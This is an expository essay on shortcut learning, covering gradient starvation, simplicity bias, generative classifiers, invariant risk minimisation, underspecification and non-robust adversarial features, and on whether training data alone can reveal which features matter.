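In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. Each example had a core feature that always matched the label, a spurious feature ten times as large that matched it 90% of the time, and 298 features of random noise. In the test data, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the model got every training example right, but its test accuracy was below 40%. The loss had fallen to about a billionth, so training had not stalled.

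The model had memorised the exceptions by their noise. The squares of an example's 298 noise values add up to about 298. When the noise values of two unrelated examples are multiplied together in matching positions, the products mostly cancel, and their sum is typically around 17, positive or negative. The model can therefore add each exception's noise pattern to its weights, which raises that exception's margin a lot and disturbs the other examples much less. Even with 100 exceptions, the combined disturbance to a common example is typically around 170, well below 298.

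A model can use the spurious feature for the common examples and memorise the exceptions by their noise features. Puli and colleagues proved that this can take smaller weights than relying on the core feature, provided that exceptions are few, the spurious feature is large and there are enough noise features. Gradient descent then converges to the shortcut. The memorised noise does not help with new exceptions, and the model gets about 30% of them right.

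Shortcuts don't require an excess of parameters, although researchers often blame them on networks having far more parameters than training examples. This model learned a shortcut with 300 weights and 1,000 examples. Puli and colleagues attribute the failure to the preference for large margins, which allows some examples to have much larger margins than others. A model that had to give every training example the same margin could do so only by using the core feature.

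Nagarajan and colleagues found a related problem without adding noise features. They represented images of handwritten digits so that a linear model could separate 0–4 from 5–9, then measured how large the weights had to be to classify the images using the digits alone. The more images there were, the larger the weights had to be. They don't explain why, though they suspect that larger samples contain more unusual and difficult cases.

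Suppose, then, that most images have a background cue that agrees with the label. Classifying all of them by the digit takes large weights, of total size $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$. Using the background for the majority leaves only the few exceptions to classify by the digit, and that takes a much smaller $\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert$. The researchers proved that, for a background cue of size 1, its weight in the largest-margin solution satisfies

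$$1-2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}}\ \le\ w_s\ \le\ \frac{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert}-1$$

If the exceptions need weights a hundredth as large, $w_s$ is at least 0.8. If they need weights just as large, $w_s$ can't be above zero.

The proofs cover linear models, but some of the experiments used deep networks. In one, most photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, and the tint was unrelated to the animal. A network trained on these pictures lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy when all the test pictures were green. Nagarajan and colleagues traced this to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels. Checking that the tints were balanced across cats and dogs would not have revealed this correlation.

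### Gradient starvation

In the worked example, each common example counts ½ at the start and only about 0.06 by step 30. Those examples make up 95% of the data and all show the core feature, but once the model gets them right by using the spurious feature, they do little to increase the core weight.

This is *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for frequent features that slow down the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended it to features of different strength. If $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ is how strongly the trained network responds to feature $j$, then feature $i$ starves feature $j$ when

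$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0$$

Making one feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. This has been proved for two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked, in networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their parameters.

A small change in the training data can determine which features a network uses. In one experiment, researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and vertical positions. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them, the network ignored the vertical position. Longer training and several standard adjustments made no difference.

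To test the explanation, Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming so confident about the easy examples that they no longer affect training. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which only 0.85% of the training pictures show blond men. An ordinary network trained to classify hair as blond or dark was right 94.6% of the time on average, but only 40.4% of the time on the group it did worst on. The penalty lowered the average to 91.6% and raised accuracy on the worst group to 83.2%.

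They also tested what networks had learned from handwritten digits whose colour usually went with the label. The ordinary network and the penalised one both did badly on blank pictures that had only the colour, with the link between colour and label reversed, so both had learned to use colour. On digits with the same reversal, the penalised network scored 67% and the ordinary one 24%. The penalised network had still learned the colour shortcut, but it had also learned enough about the digits' shapes to outweigh it. This supports the starvation account, although the researchers caution that they used the test setting to tune the penalty.

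### Simplicity bias

In the worked example, the spurious feature has an advantage because it is large. In neural networks, a feature can also have an advantage because the rule that uses it is simple. Standard training tends to find simple rules before complicated ones, or instead of them, a tendency called *simplicity bias*.

It is hard to define a "simple" feature in a photograph, so Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they could define simplicity exactly. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify examples as accurately as that feature allows. One piece is enough if all positive examples have a value above zero and all negative ones a value below, but the boundary needs four if the two classes alternate in five bands of values.

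Researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature, which a single cut divides by label, and many complex features, which divide into five bands. Every feature predicted the label perfectly, but the networks used only the simple one. Scrambling all the complex features didn't change the networks' answers, even when there were 249 of them. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the complex ones and got everything right, so the complex features weren't too hard to learn.

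They found the same thing with images. Each picture had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the vehicles at random did not change their accuracy, although one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it could not use the digit.

The bias can even lower the score on an i.i.d. test. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it predicted the label at most 95% of the time, and kept the complex features that predicted it every time. The networks still used the simple feature and scored about 95%. Searching over learning rates and other training settings didn't fix this.

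Simplicity bias can explain failures in practice only if real spurious features are usually simpler than core ones, which Shah and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. The hypothesis fits many known cases. For example, a letter in the corner of an X-ray is surely simpler than the appearance of pneumonia. But nobody has a general way to measure the complexity of a feature in real images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier evidence comes from partly artificial datasets for this reason. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can also hurt a network's performance on one group of examples just because that group is more complex for the network, even if the data are balanced and have no obvious shortcut.

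### A proof for a nonlinear problem

Most of the proofs above cover linear models or networks that behave almost like them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a small network that has to learn a nonlinear rule. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called XOR ("exclusive or"). Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number, the spurious feature, equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of cases, and a network can use it without combining it with other numbers. The remaining numbers are noise. The network has two layers, both trained, and every batch consists of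 new examples.

LaBonte and Muthukumar divide the training into three phases.

- *Phase Ia* is very short. Each unit in the network has a weight on the spurious feature and a weight on its own output, and the two start with random signs. By the end of this phase the signs match in every unit.
- *Phase Ib* is longer but still brief. The matching signs reinforce each other, and the spurious weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow at a similar rate but from a much smaller start. When the phase ends, the network's answer on nearly every input is just the third number.
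- *Phase II* takes up most of the training. The network is now confident about the common examples, so the spurious weights grow more slowly. The XOR weights almost stop growing, because each update to them shrinks exponentially as that confidence increases.

So the XOR rule first falls behind and is then suppressed, much as in gradient starvation. As $d$ grows, accuracy at the end of training approaches 100% on the common examples and 0% on the exceptions. By then the network has seen enough examples that it would have learned XOR without the spurious feature.

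The proof of suppression requires $\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1/\ln d$, so the share of exceptions must shrink toward zero as the inputs get longer. The earlier phases don't depend on this condition. If the share of exceptions is fixed, the outcome can be different. In simulations with 100 input numbers and a large enough $\lambda$, the spurious weights grew, then shrank, and several units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps. Other units kept the spurious feature, so the trained network contained both features, which matters for methods that retrain only the last layer.

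LaBonte and Muthukumar also worked out a simplified version with a single unit, in which the XOR weight grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is about 0.28 for 5% exceptions and 0.05 for 0.5%. As in the two-feature example, rarer exceptions mean a longer wait.

The theorem covers two-layer networks, inputs made only of +1s and −1s, one useful rule and one spurious feature. The proof also assumes that each example is used once, whereas examples are reused in real training. Still, the theorem shows that shortcuts are not limited to linear models.

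### Classifiers that model the whole input

All the classifiers discussed so far are *discriminative*. They learn $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, and once they can predict the label, training does little to make them learn anything else about the input. A *generative* classifier learns $p(x\mid y)$, the probability of the input given each label, and uses Bayes' rule to pick the label with the highest $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$. To model pictures of waterbirds well, it has to account for the bird as well as the water, because modeling the water alone doesn't bring its loss close to zero.

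Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) compared the two approaches in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. For images, they trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from a picture, and gave it the label of each training picture. To classify a new picture, they made many copies with different random noise, had the model remove the noise from each copy given each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest average error. For text, they trained a language model with the label placed before each passage and chose the label that made the passage most probable.

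They used five standard benchmarks, trained every model from scratch, and chose settings using only data from the training distribution. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, the benchmarks were Camelyon17 (tissue slides, tested on slides from a new hospital), FMoW (satellite images, tested on images from a different period and the worst region) and CivilComments (detecting toxic comments). The discriminative methods were ERM and three methods designed to reduce reliance on spurious features. "Shifted" in this table means the new hospital for Camelyon17 and the worst group for the others.

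| Benchmark | ERM, ordinary test (%) | Generative, ordinary test (%) | ERM, shifted (%) | Best discriminative, shifted (%) | Generative, shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

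The generative classifier did best under shift on all five datasets. Its lead over the best alternative was very large on Waterbirds but only half a percentage point on CelebA. On CivilComments, it lost more than ten points on the ordinary test.

Li and colleagues measured how strongly majority and minority examples changed the model at different points in training. In the discriminative model for CivilComments, the influence of the majority examples quickly fell to almost nothing, as gradient starvation predicts. In the generative model, both kinds of example had similar influence throughout training, and their influence rose slightly.

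They also checked other explanations. The image model had 395 million parameters and the smallest discriminative network had 26 million, but larger discriminative networks did no better. On CivilComments, they compared training objectives using the same architecture. The discriminative version scored 35.7% on the worst group, and training it to model the text as well, without conditioning on the label, produced a score of 35.4%. The generative version scored 61.4%. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper, but it covers only one text dataset. The image comparisons also changed the architecture, which could explain some of the generative model's advantage on images.

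In artificial data, the advantage of generative classifiers depended on how reliable the core feature was. When its values varied little within each class, a simple generative classifier gave almost no weight to the spurious feature after 16 training examples, while logistic regression (the linear model from the worked example) needed thousands to do the same. When the core feature varied four times as much, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on ordinary and shifted tests. Li and colleagues conclude that generative classifiers rely most on the features that match the label most consistently. This tendency would probably not have helped with DeGrave's COVID-19 data, in which the source of a film matched the label every time.

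Another obstacle is that a diffusion classifier has to run many times for every label it considers. Li and colleagues say this currently takes too much computation to be practical.

### The same bias helps networks generalise

Simply removing simplicity bias would be a mistake, because it may also help networks do well on new data. Large networks can fit even random labels perfectly, so a low training error doesn't explain that success. Many researchers think networks succeed because gradient descent is biased toward simple rules, and simple rules that fit the training data tend to hold for new examples.

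The argument is fairly precise for linear models. If there are more features than training examples, infinitely many sets of weights can classify the training data perfectly, and some of them are useless on new data. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that gradient descent selects the solution with the largest margin. It adds that, if the margin is large enough, standard results in learning theory guarantee good performance on new data from the same source. The same bias toward large margins leads to the shortcut in Puli's experiment.

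Pezeshki and colleagues similarly argue that when the strongest features are also predictive in use, gradient starvation keeps the network from fitting accidental details by limiting what it learns from weaker features. Their penalty on large outputs lowered average accuracy on CelebA by three points but did not reduce accuracy on ordinary tests with three sets of small photographs.

Shah and colleagues' noisy feature shows that a preference for simple rules can hurt even on data from the same source as the training data. But a learner with no preference among the rules that fit its data would have no basis for predicting anything new. The preference helps when the simplest predictive feature is a core feature and hurts when that feature is spurious, and in general the training data can't show which it is.

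## Can a system tell from its data alone which features matter?

In general, a system can't tell from its data alone which features matter. More data from the same source doesn't help, because identical data can come from situations in which different features matter. Philosophers and statisticians made versions of this point long before anyone trained an image classifier. More recent results are narrower, but they also show what extra information would settle the question.

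### Grue, ducklings and free lunches

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made up the word "grue" and discussed it in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is grue if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they make conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after the date.

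"Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". He thought we prefer "green" because people have long used it to make predictions. The example shows that we can't justify expecting green emeralds by saying that this fits the observations better, though it doesn't make blue emeralds a serious possibility.

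Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, from the 1960s, shows that every pair of objects is equally alike if you measure similarity by counting shared properties and include every logically possible property. A property here is any way of picking out some of the objects. Take two ordinary ducklings and an ugly one. The ordinary ducklings share two properties, being one of the ordinary pair and being one of the three. The ugly duckling also shares exactly two properties with each of the others. With $n$ objects, any two share $2^{n-2}$ properties. One pair can be more alike than another only if someone decides that some properties count for more.

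Real data never give every possible property equal weight. A camera, for example, selects certain properties by recording brightness and colour at each point. Similarity between photographs is therefore still meaningful under the theorem, but it depends on that selection.

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) shows that if every possible way of labelling the inputs is equally likely, all learners have the same average accuracy on inputs that were not in their training set. For yes-or-no labels, that average is 50%, because half of the labellings that fit the training examples give any particular unseen input a "yes" and half give it a "no".

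That assumption makes the labels equivalent to coin tosses, and nobody thinks real labels are like that. The theorem is therefore no evidence that all learners do equally well on X-rays. It does imply that a learner can beat chance on unseen inputs only if its inductive bias suits the problem.

The next result needs only two alternatives, both sensible. This makes it harder to dismiss as irrelevant to practice than the previous three arguments, which all rely on counting absurd alternatives alongside sensible ones.

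### Two causal stories for the same data

An *environment* is a part of the data, such as the records from one hospital, whose spurious relations differ from those in other parts. An *invariant feature* has the same relation to the answer in every environment, and researchers use it as a formal stand-in for a core feature. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) asked whether a learner can find the invariant features when the data come from several environments but nobody recorded which environment each example came from.

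Their example has two features and a yes-or-no label. The data could be pictures of handwritten digits in red or green ink, where the digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time and its colour 85% of the time. Here are two ways such data could arise, each with two environments of equal size.

- Shape determines the label, apart from random errors in 25% of cases. Colour then follows the label, and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Shape is the invariant feature.
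- Colour determines the label, apart from random errors in 15% of cases. Shape then follows the label, and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Colour is the invariant feature.

In both stories, whether the shape matches the label is independent of whether the colour does, so the share of each kind of example in the pooled data is the product of two probabilities, one for shape and one for colour.

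| Matches the label | Calculation | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.0375 |

Both stories give exactly these four numbers, so a billion more examples would let you estimate the numbers more precisely but wouldn't show you which story is true. The difference matters if the system moves to a new environment in which the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. If shape was the invariant feature, the shape rule still gets 75% right and the colour rule gets 10%. If colour was the invariant feature, the colour rule still gets 85% and the shape rule gets 10%.

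Lin and colleagues proved that the same problem arises with any data pooled from several environments in which some features are spurious. They define the invariant features as the direct causes of the label. A different division of the features, in which at least some of the spurious ones are invariant, could always have produced the same distribution of inputs and labels. No method given only inputs and labels can be right in both cases.

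### What happens when methods guess

Several methods are meant to find invariant features without environment labels. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) proposed one, called EIIL, in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*. EIIL first trains an ordinary classifier. It then sorts the training examples into two artificial environments, chosen so that the relation between the classifier's output and the label differs as much as possible between them. If the classifier relied on colour, one environment gets the examples whose colour matches the label and the other gets the rest. Finally, EIIL trains a new model to use only features whose relation to the label is the same in both environments.

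This works if the first classifier learned the spurious feature. Lin and colleagues built one version of the coloured digits where it does and one where it doesn't. The table gives accuracy in a new environment where the spurious feature matches the label 10% of the time. LfF ("learning from failures") also needs no environment labels; it gives extra weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses environment labels.

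| Method | Environment labels? | Shape matters (%) | Colour matters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM, given only the invariant feature | – | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL slightly outperforms IRM when shape matters but fails badly when colour matters. It succeeds in the first case because it assumes that whatever ordinary training picks up first is spurious. The pooled training data have the same distribution in both cases, so any fixed assumption about which feature is spurious must fail in one of them.

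Creager and colleagues had found the same weakness themselves. They varied the share of labels flipped at random, which changes how well shape predicts the label. When fewer than 10% were flipped, shape predicted the label better than colour did. At those settings, ordinary training learned shape and did well, but EIIL failed. EIIL did well at every setting when they gave it a first classifier written to use only colour, but this meant they had specified which feature to ignore.

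The assumption often holds. On the waterbird photographs, EIIL put most birds on the "wrong" background into the same environment, and accuracy on the worst group rose from 60.3% to 78.7%. But the assumption held because of how these birds and backgrounds are related, which can't be deduced from the pixels and labels alone.

In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) proved a similar impossibility for graphs, such as diagrams of molecules. They also proposed two assumptions under which learning is possible without environment labels. Every spurious feature's relation to the label must vary between environments, and the invariant and spurious features must differ in how strongly they are associated with the label. They believe these assumptions resolve Lin's counterexample.

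As the paper states it, the second condition doesn't settle which story about the digits is right. Both stories satisfy it, since shape and colour never match the label equally often in the same environment. To choose between them, you would also have to know which feature is stronger, or have some other reason to think that a particular model follows the spurious feature. The paper's method does rely on an assistant model that is sensitive to shifts between environments. A chemist might well have grounds for such a choice, but they would come from knowledge of chemistry rather than from the data alone.

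### How environment labels help

In the digits example, environment labels make it easy to tell which feature matters. If shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, shape is the invariant feature. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this comparison into a training objective for cases where nobody has listed the features in advance.

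IRM splits the model into two parts. The first, $\Phi$, turns the input into features, and the second, $w$, turns those features into a prediction. If $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

The condition after "subject to" requires a single $w$ to be the best choice in every environment. If $\Phi$ keeps only the colour, the best prediction is that the label matches the colour with probability 80% in one environment and 90% in the other, and no single $w$ can give both answers. If $\Phi$ keeps only the shape, the best prediction is that the label matches the shape with probability 75% in both environments, so a single $w$ can be best in both. If the model could only answer "yes" or "no" instead of predicting probabilities, going by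 colour would be the best rule in both environments, and colour would pass the test.

The exact objective is very hard to optimise because each condition contains an optimisation problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ makes the whole prediction, and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient is zero when scaling the predictions slightly up or down would not lower the loss in that environment.

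With the logistic loss, a model that predicts from colour, with its confidence set to the pooled rate of 85%, has an output of $\pm\ln(0.85/0.15)\approx\pm1.73$. The gradient is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) ≈ 0.087 in the first environment, where the model is overconfident, and about −0.087 in the second, where it is underconfident. The squares add up to 0.015. A model that predicts from shape, with its confidence set to 75%, has no penalty, but its loss over the two environments is higher by about 0.28. The shape model therefore beats this colour model only if $\lambda$ is above about 19. A developer who chose $\lambda$ by the loss on an ordinary held-out set would tend to set it too low, because colour predicts better on that set.

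IRM can't be used if the records of where examples came from are gone. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers often destroy this information. The original images behind MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, came from different writers under different conditions. The people who assembled the popular version shuffled the images so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. This shuffling allows a fair i.i.d. test but discards the evidence about which features stay the same from one writer to the next.

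### How many environments, and how different

Two environments are enough for the digits because there is only one spurious feature. When there are more spurious features, a combination of them can look invariant. Suppose two features each equal the label (+1 or −1) multiplied by some strength, plus a fixed amount of noise. Their strengths are 1 and 2 in the first environment, and 2 and 1 in the second. Each feature's relation to the label changes, but their sum has a strength of 3 in both environments, so IRM has no basis for rejecting it. In a new environment where both strengths are −1, the sum points to the wrong label. A third training environment with strengths of 1 and 1 would have shown that the sum is not invariant, because its strength there would be 2.

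Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved a general version of this in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They assumed unlimited data from every environment and inputs that are a linear mixture of the underlying features. IRM then finds the best predictor that uses only invariant features if there are more environments than dimensions of spurious variation. Otherwise, its solution relies on spurious features. A predictor that uses only spurious features can even have a lower training loss than the best invariant one.

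The nonlinear case is worse. However the inputs are generated from the features, there is a predictor that nearly satisfies IRM's objective and behaves almost exactly like the ideal invariant predictor on the training environments, but acts like an ordinarily trained model in sufficiently different environments. If the spurious correlations are reversed in those environments, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof shows only that such predictors exist, and gradient descent may not find them. IRM's mixed record on real benchmarks may also have other causes. Arjovsky and colleagues often found two environments sufficient in practice, although their linear theorem also requires many more.

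The amount that spurious features change between environments matters, as well as the number of environments. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) call this amount $\gamma$ in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* In their main model, each spurious feature is a multiple of the label plus noise, and the multiple can differ between environments. If it never differs, the invariant features can't be identified, however much data there is. This happens, for example, when the "environments" are random halves of a single dataset.

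If the environments do differ, and differ in enough directions, the number of examples needed from each one is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the input, $k$ is the number of invariant ones and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement, while doubling the difference between them cuts it to a quarter. The condition about directions matters: two hospitals with very different scanners reveal nothing about a cue that both share. The paper's sufficient condition for covering every direction is one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, which agrees with Rosenfeld's count. The formula assumes linear relations and Gaussian noise, so it is a guide to what matters and can't tell a hospital how many scans to collect.

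In simulations, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, using ten times as much data raised that share from 70% to 100%. The results on real photographs are less clear. IRM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74% to 86% between the "low diversity" and "high diversity" settings, but ordinary training, which ignores environments, also rose, from 68% to 84%. The "high diversity" setting also had a weaker link between bird and background, which probably explains much of the improvement.

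Even when the data contain enough information to identify the invariant feature, finding it may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search would find the feature from a moderate amount of data, but no efficient algorithm could. Their proof relies on an unproven assumption about the difficulty of a related search problem. The cases are also specially built worst cases, and Zhou and colleagues list several kinds of structure that make the search easy.

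Developers who have no environment labels can sometimes use other records, such as the date or place of a photograph. Lin and colleagues propose a method that learns to divide the data by such a variable, and they proved when it works. Once the invariant features are known, the variable must carry no further information about the label. It must also be possible to divide the data by the variable so that each spurious feature's relation to the label changes between groups. A variable computed from the labels does not work, nor does letting an algorithm assign each example freely to an environment, as EIIL does.

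They tried this on celebrity photographs in which smiling was correlated with gender. The method was given annotations such as age and eyeglasses, but not gender. Its accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with one annotation, the same as ordinary training, and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which was given the gender annotations, reached 75.0%. People had to write the annotations the method used and judge that they met the conditions.

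### Equally good models that behave differently

Using colour lowers the training loss on the coloured digits, so any well-trained model will use it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure. Another example in the paper is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions. The marks contained some of the doctors' judgement, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse.

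*Underspecification* is a different problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on an i.i.d. test. One of them may use the right features, but the procedure can't distinguish it from the rest. Stars and moons are a clear case, since shape and position both predict the answer perfectly and the training data contain no examples in which they disagree.

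D'Amour and colleagues looked for this in full-scale systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predicting patients' health from their records. They trained the same model several times on the same data, changing only details such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The resulting models had equivalent scores on held-out data. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to check one behaviour, such as accuracy for a subgroup or on altered images.

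Scores on the stress tests varied from copy to copy in every application. A structural conflict alone should have made all the copies fail in the same way, so it wasn't the only problem. A developer who trains one model, checks its held-out accuracy and releases it therefore lets an arbitrary number determine some of the model's behaviour in use.

It also means that if one of the equally accurate models has learned the right features, a developer with a suitable test can select it and get better behaviour without losing accuracy on the original task. But when models all rely on the same feature, that doesn't show that the data determined which feature matters. In Shah's experiments, two features each predicted the labels perfectly, and the networks consistently relied on the simpler one because of simplicity bias.

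### Useful features that people can't see

In the cases so far, a person could easily tell which feature should count. *Adversarial examples* are images changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Many researchers treated them as malfunctions caused by quirks of high-dimensional spaces or accidents of the training sample. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the changes often alter features that do predict the label.

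They treat a feature as a function $f$ that assigns a number to each input, and take the label $y$ to be +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, and robustly useful if it remains so after the worst change $\delta$ from some permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0\qquad\text{(useful)}$$

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0\qquad\text{(robustly useful)}$$

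This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the $\gamma$ for environments. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robustly useful. It helps classify ordinary images, but a small change to an image can make it point to the wrong answer.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For each picture in the training set, Ilyas and colleagues chose another category at random, altered the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier put the picture in that category, and relabelled it to match. A picture labelled "cat" might still show a dog to a person. They then trained a new classifier on these pictures, and it did well on normal photographs with normal labels. What people could see in the training pictures had almost no connection to the labels, so the classifier must have learned from the tiny alterations.

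In the reverse experiment, they rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes. Ordinary training on those images produced a classifier that was also fairly resistant.

Later papers dispute parts of this account. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which would make them much less alien. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that a system should be able to learn good general representations from a truly useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports that some adversarial examples don't use non-robust features and instead exploit blind spots of one network, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues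 had allowed for. A successful attack therefore doesn't prove that the network was using a real pattern.

The experiment with mislabelled pictures is still evidence that some patterns people can't see predict the label in new photographs from the same source. An i.i.d. test therefore gives no reason to reject these patterns. People object to them because a change nobody can see shouldn't switch a classifier's answer from dog to cat. That requirement enters the mathematics through $\Delta$, the set of changes that a person has declared irrelevant. The experiment doesn't test whether the patterns would still predict the label with a different camera or in another country.

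### What people have to supply

Developers constantly make such declarations, often without thinking of them as claims about relevance. The most obvious example is the choice of labels, which determines whether a system trained on the waterbird photographs learns about birds or habitats.

The choice of inputs can remove a spurious feature entirely. For comparison with IRM, Zhou and colleagues trained a model on coloured digits converted to grey. With 500 training examples, it got 82% right in the shifted test, compared with 72% for IRM, which had to learn from the environments that colour was unreliable. On Lin's second set of digits, where colour determines the label, the same conversion would have removed the feature the model needed.

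Developers also need judgement to choose how to split data into environments. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting by an arbitrary variable can introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance the developer wants to find. Dividing X-rays by hospital is sensible if the disease looks the same everywhere, but dividing them by diagnosis would be useless because every X-ray in a group would have the same label.

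*Augmentation* means adding altered copies of training examples with their original labels. A developer who adds mirror images of animals is asserting that left and right don't matter. This works for cats but not for many written letters. Rotation can also change the correct label, since a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. A developer who trains a system on adversarial examples is similarly asserting that small changes to pixels don't matter.

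All of these depend on the system's purpose. D'Amour and colleagues compare answering questions with translating. A question-answering system should draw on knowledge of the world, while a translator should stick to the meaning of the sentence even if the sentence is false. The same association between words can therefore be a core feature in question answering and a spurious feature in translation.

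### Can a preference for simplicity do the job?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues give the best general reply to Wolpert in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023). The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Almost all possible datasets have no short program. For example, fewer than one in 500 strings of bits can be shortened by ten bits or more. Patternless data therefore dominate Wolpert's average, but real data have patterns. Goldblum and colleagues argue that a general preference for simple explanations suits many kinds of real problems. In support, they found that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and that even untrained language models with random weights favoured simple sequences.

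This is a good answer to the no-free-lunch theorem, because one broad bias can help a learner beat chance on many problems without a separate set of human assumptions for each. It also gives some reason to prefer "green" to "grue", although the length of a program depends on the programming language, much as Goodman's argument depends on which words a speaker starts with.

Preferring the simpler story doesn't answer Lin and colleagues, because their two stories are equally simple. Exchanging the features and adjusting a few percentages turns one into the other. A learner that preferred the feature that is easier to compute, which in the digits is surely colour, would choose colour in both versions of the data and be wrong whenever shape mattered. Any other fixed preference has the same problem. The evidence from image networks is also discouraging, since the simpler feature is often the spurious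 one.

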